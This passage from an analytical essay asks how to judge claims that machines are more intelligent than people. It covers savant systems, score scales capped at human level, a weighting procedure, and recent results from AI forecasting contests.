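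Using people as the standard doesn't solve this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably also have general intelligence. People can't detect electrical fields in water, communicate with dolphins by echolocation, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. People also depend on particular surroundings as much as a language model depends on a power supply, so it would be unfair to judge the model by how well it copes in a desert.

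They call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. A familiar intelligence thinks as we do. Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who "we" are. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to most people than an octopus's, and a neighbour's is more familiar than that of a hunter-gatherer on another continent.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls systems such as ChatGPT "savant systems", meaning that they far exceed people at some things and fall below them at others. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the related term "savant syndrome".) To behave just like a normal human, a savant system would have to lose some of its skills as well as gain the ones it lacks, so it may never go through a stage at which it resembles us. Schneider warns that anyone who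 waits for such a stage before expecting superintelligence may be caught off guard.

Good's own argument supports the warning. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design still better ones, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". This requires only a machine that surpasses people at designing machines, even if it doesn't surpass them at poetry or diplomacy.

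Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two practical conclusions. The first is that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. An image-recognition program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after researchers alter the picture too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken these mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also make mistakes that would look ridiculous to a different kind of mind, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they are unintelligent.

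The second is that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities. Solving the puzzles in such a test may indicate wider abilities in people, but that link needn't hold for machines. The Yale Review adds that tests for humans rest on the assumption that the person taking them has not memorised large parts of the internet.

Both conclusions are sound, but how much a failure matters depends on the claim. One failure hardly counts against the claim that a machine is more intelligent than people on the whole. But a machine doesn't meet Good's definition if even one person does better than it at a single intellectual activity.

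The argument about Model X and Model Y shows only that the order of some things depends on the model. Every plausible model would rank a competent adult above an earthworm. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar comparison themselves when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If a comparison of narrowness can hold under different metrics, so can some comparisons of intelligence.

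Strangeness alone does not prevent comparison either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how AI minds might be alien, points out that some approaches allow an AI to be radically non-human and still compare it with people on reasoning, planning or learning. Similarly, an engineer can measure the force of a crocodile's jaws and of a hydraulic press, even though the two work very differently.

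### A scale that stops at the human level

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong answer if its scale ends too soon. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each of their ten ability scores at roughly the level of a well-educated adult. The cap suits their aim of testing whether a machine has reached that level, but it means the scores can't be used to tell whether a machine has passed it.

Suppose an adult has full marks on all ten abilities and so scores 100. One machine equals her on nine but can't store new memories, so it scores 90. Another also can't store new memories but is better than every living person at the other nine, and it scores 90 too. The scale can't distinguish these machines and ranks both below the adult. If engineers give the second machine a perfect memory, its score rises to 100, and it appears to tie with her. The cap removes from the score whatever exceeds the human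 standard, which Schneider says would need to be removed from a savant system in reality.

A chart of such scores could be badly misleading. Progress would seem to slow as machines approached 100, and a reader might conclude that human intelligence is close to a natural limit, when only the scale has a limit. A machine can outscore an adult who lacks full marks, but by no more than the marks that adult is missing.

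Many other measures have the same problem. People could solve every environment in the ARC-AGI-3 test, so a score of 100% can't show whether a model is as good as they are or far better. The Google DeepMind framework reports the percentage of adults that a system outperforms on each ability. This can show that a system beats everyone in the sample but not by how much, which matters for claims with words like "far" or "greatly".

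Simply removing the cap would let a pocket calculator earn a high total again. It is safer to keep the criteria separate, measure each one on a scale that continues past the best human performance, and combine them only if necessary. Contests help here because no designer has to decide in advance what counts as a perfect score. For example, a chess program can keep improving its rating after it has beaten every person.

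### How to test the claim

These points suggest a procedure with four steps.

1. Name both sides. The people may be average adults, the best specialists in each field, or a group working together. The machine may be a single system, or "machines" may mean whichever one is best at each task.
2. List the criteria before looking at the results, and check that each scale continues above the human level.
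3. Look for dominance. If one side dominates the other, there is no need for weights.
4. If neither side dominates, decide which weights are reasonable, and see whether the same side stays ahead with all of them.

Under the supervaluationist rule, the claim is true on that list of criteria if the machine is ahead on every reasonable weighting, false if it is ahead on none, and indeterminate otherwise.

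### A narrow claim about forecasting

Forecasting is a good place to try the procedure, because people and machines can answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so neither can have memorised them. On the website Metaculus, forecasters estimate the chances of future events and earn points for accuracy. In one contest, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

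In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. A few weeks earlier, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had given the standings for 20 August. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but only a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

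A separate contest compared bots with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (*p* = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. They still do better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

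Whether AI forecasts better than people therefore depends on which people. An AI system beat every human entrant in one open contest. The best bots are about level with professionals, so it is safe to say they are better than an average adult at questions like these. Whether they are better than the best professionals is unknown but not indeterminate, because a few thousand more questions could show which side is ahead.

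The claim also needs to specify which machines it covers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that the leading systems are usually specialised ones from forecasting start-ups, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. The size of the team matters too, because adding members can make a team's forecasts worse. When Wilson combined all 274 bots, the team trailed the professionals by 12 points per question instead of 0.26.

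Forecasting may also be more than one criterion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It argued that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, whereas its own forecasters barely reacted to dramatic news about the US central bank and were right. It also objected that the questions in Metaculus's contests are all short-term. The company has an interest in the result, but its second objection is fair, since skill at predicting the next few months need not extend to the next ten years.

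Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, such as whether the Democrats will win an election. He adds that nobody has yet established how well it does on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A judge who treats short-term, long-term and conditional forecasting as separate criteria can call the best systems excellent at the first and withhold judgment on the other two.

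### The general claim

As of December 2026, no machine is known to meet Good's definition. The bots in the forecasting contest don't meet it, because they don't "far surpass" the people who still finish ahead of them. General models are also worse than ordinary adults at retaining what they learn and at controlling a body. Given these gaps and the close result in forecasting, Bostrom's version, which requires machines to be better in "virtually all domains", is also false on any ordinary list of domains. Both versions could become true later.

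To judge the weaker claim that the best language models are more intelligent overall than people, we have to decide how much weight to give each ability. In the table, a judge has scored a model against two groups of people. A score is positive if the model is ahead and negative if the people are, and the scale has no upper limit. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured all these abilities on one scale.

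| Criterion | Against an ordinary adult | Against the best specialist in each field |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +40 | +5 |
| Knowledge | +40 | +5 |
| Adapting to new tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting learning | −40 | −40 |
| Controlling a body | −20 | −20 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **+4** | **−10** |

Suppose any weight between 10% and 30% is reasonable for each criterion. The model's average lead over an ordinary adult then ranges from −10 to +18, so the claim is indeterminate. Its lead over the best specialists ranges from −17 to −3, so the claim is false with any reasonable weights. If the judge decides that controlling a body isn't part of intelligence and keeps the same limits on the weights of the other four criteria, the model's lead over an ordinary adult ranges from +4 to +20, and the claim is true.

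With these scores, two people who disagree about whether the model is more intelligent than an ordinary adult should discuss whether bodily control belongs on the list. Once they agree to leave it out, no remaining disagreement about weights can change the result. With different scores, the deciding issue might be lasting learning instead. In either case, the model is more like the lamp post than the ship, because it is well ahead in some abilities and behind in others.

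Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions can therefore show that a claim is indeterminate, but not that it is meaningless. The claim that machines are more intelligent than humans is incomplete if the speaker doesn't specify which humans or what criteria, but listeners can usually ask or guess from the context.

The claim that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person, or that AI doubles in intelligence every year, needs a scale with a real zero and equal units, like the one for length. Until someone finds such a scale for intelligence, these claims can't be true or false, even when the claim that a machine is "more intelligent" can. When Kelly asked AI experts for evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, they agreed that they had no way to measure it. A company can still say that its new model completes tasks ten times as long as the old one could, because hours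 have a real zero.
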